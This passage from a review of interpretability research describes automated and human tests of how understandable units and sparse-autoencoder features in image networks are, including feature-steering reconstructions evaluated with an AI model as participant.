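The first square bracket measures how much better the strong photograph fits the strong examples than the weak ones, and the second does the same for the weak photograph. The function σ turns the difference between the two brackets into a probability. This is 0.5 if both photographs fit equally well and approaches 1 as the strong photograph fits better, at a rate controlled by the constant α. A unit's score is the average over 20 questions.

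The scores correlated with the 2023 human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Because each unit had only about 30 human answers, even a perfect score would have correlated at only about 0.82 across units. To test the score's predictions on new units, the researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in Inception-V1 and in ResNet-50, and tested 236 more people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

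DreamSim predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow, even though it only compares how images look and forms no hypothesis about the unit. People taking the test may therefore also be answering largely by resemblance, without working out what the unit detects.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using dataset examples. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with Inception-V1 the highest. Much of the early research on feature visualisation used Inception-V1, so impressions from that work may be too optimistic for other networks. The best units scored about the same in every network, and most of the difference between networks came from how many units scored near 0.5. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

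Depth had a more complicated effect than the human study could detect with its small sample. On average, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of a network, rose steadily and then fell again in the last tenth. Units in linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in normalisation layers. Wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if narrow layers have to pack several features into each unit. But width often changes with depth, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

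One ResNet-50's average score was above 0.5 even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more useful ones that are harder to recognise. A unit may therefore score highly only because it detects something simple.

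For feature visualisations, the score again ranked networks much as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. However, the large survey used only dataset examples, so its findings about depth, width and training may not hold for optimised images. The score also shares the weaknesses of the test it imitates, including weak examples that allow answers by elimination. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several themes, because a single score cannot distinguish the two.

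### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO image, nine dataset examples and heat maps showing where the feature was active in them.

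The clicking score depends on how active the feature is at the chosen point. A click where the activation equals the image's average scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest point scores 1. If 70% of the image is below the average, a click at a point stronger than 85% of the image is halfway in rank between the average and the strongest point, so it scores 0.75. Random clicking on such an image would score 0.40 on average. Random clicking scores lower when the activation is more concentrated, so chance is not exactly 0.5 for every feature.

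The analysis covered 377 participants. Below, the clicking score is a percentage, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

| Network | Trained on | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
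| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B was easier to understand than the four networks of similar size trained without class labels. Networks whose features were active in small, concentrated areas scored higher. The scoring rule can't explain this, because random clicks on such features score lower. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

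The researchers chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour networks trained on class labels. Participants also saw all three kinds of help together, so the results do not show how much the MACO image contributed.

### Turning a feature up and down

Recent work also looks for better evidence to show people. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph, change the strength of one sparse-autoencoder feature inside a vision transformer, and turn the altered activations back into an image. For each patch where the feature is prominent, they compute

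new activations = old activations + (γ − 1) × z × w

Here z is the feature's strength in that patch, and w is its direction, meaning how much it changes each activation. Setting γ to 2 doubles the feature, setting it to 0 removes it, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. A separately trained decoder then produces the picture.

Comparing the weakened and strengthened versions can separate properties that usually appear together. The dataset examples for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents the colour.

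To measure the benefit, Gu and colleagues used a version of the two-photograph test with an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the participant. They chose 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs for each. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation, which should make elimination harder. They used two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

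| Photographs and network | Strong examples | Strong examples and reconstructions | Strong and weak examples | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
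| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the strong and weak examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight cases and slightly reduced it in the other, DINOv3 on ImageNet. The average gain over all eight was 1.0 point, about a fifth of the gain from adding weak examples to the strong ones. Reconstructions helped most for birds and cars, where features differ in small details. Written descriptions of the features, without any images, did worse than strong examples in every case.

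One AI model made these gains using the images, and people might benefit more or less. The comparison also left out images made by activation maximisation, so it doesn't show whether reconstructions are better than ordinary feature visualisations.

The reconstructions are not fully reliable either. When the researchers turned a patch feature up or down, its measured response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for class-token features, which they changed indirectly by adjusting a combination of patch features. They attribute the failures to the limits of current autoencoders and decoders. Before using a reconstruction to interpret a feature, a researcher can run it through the network again to check that the feature's activation changed as intended.
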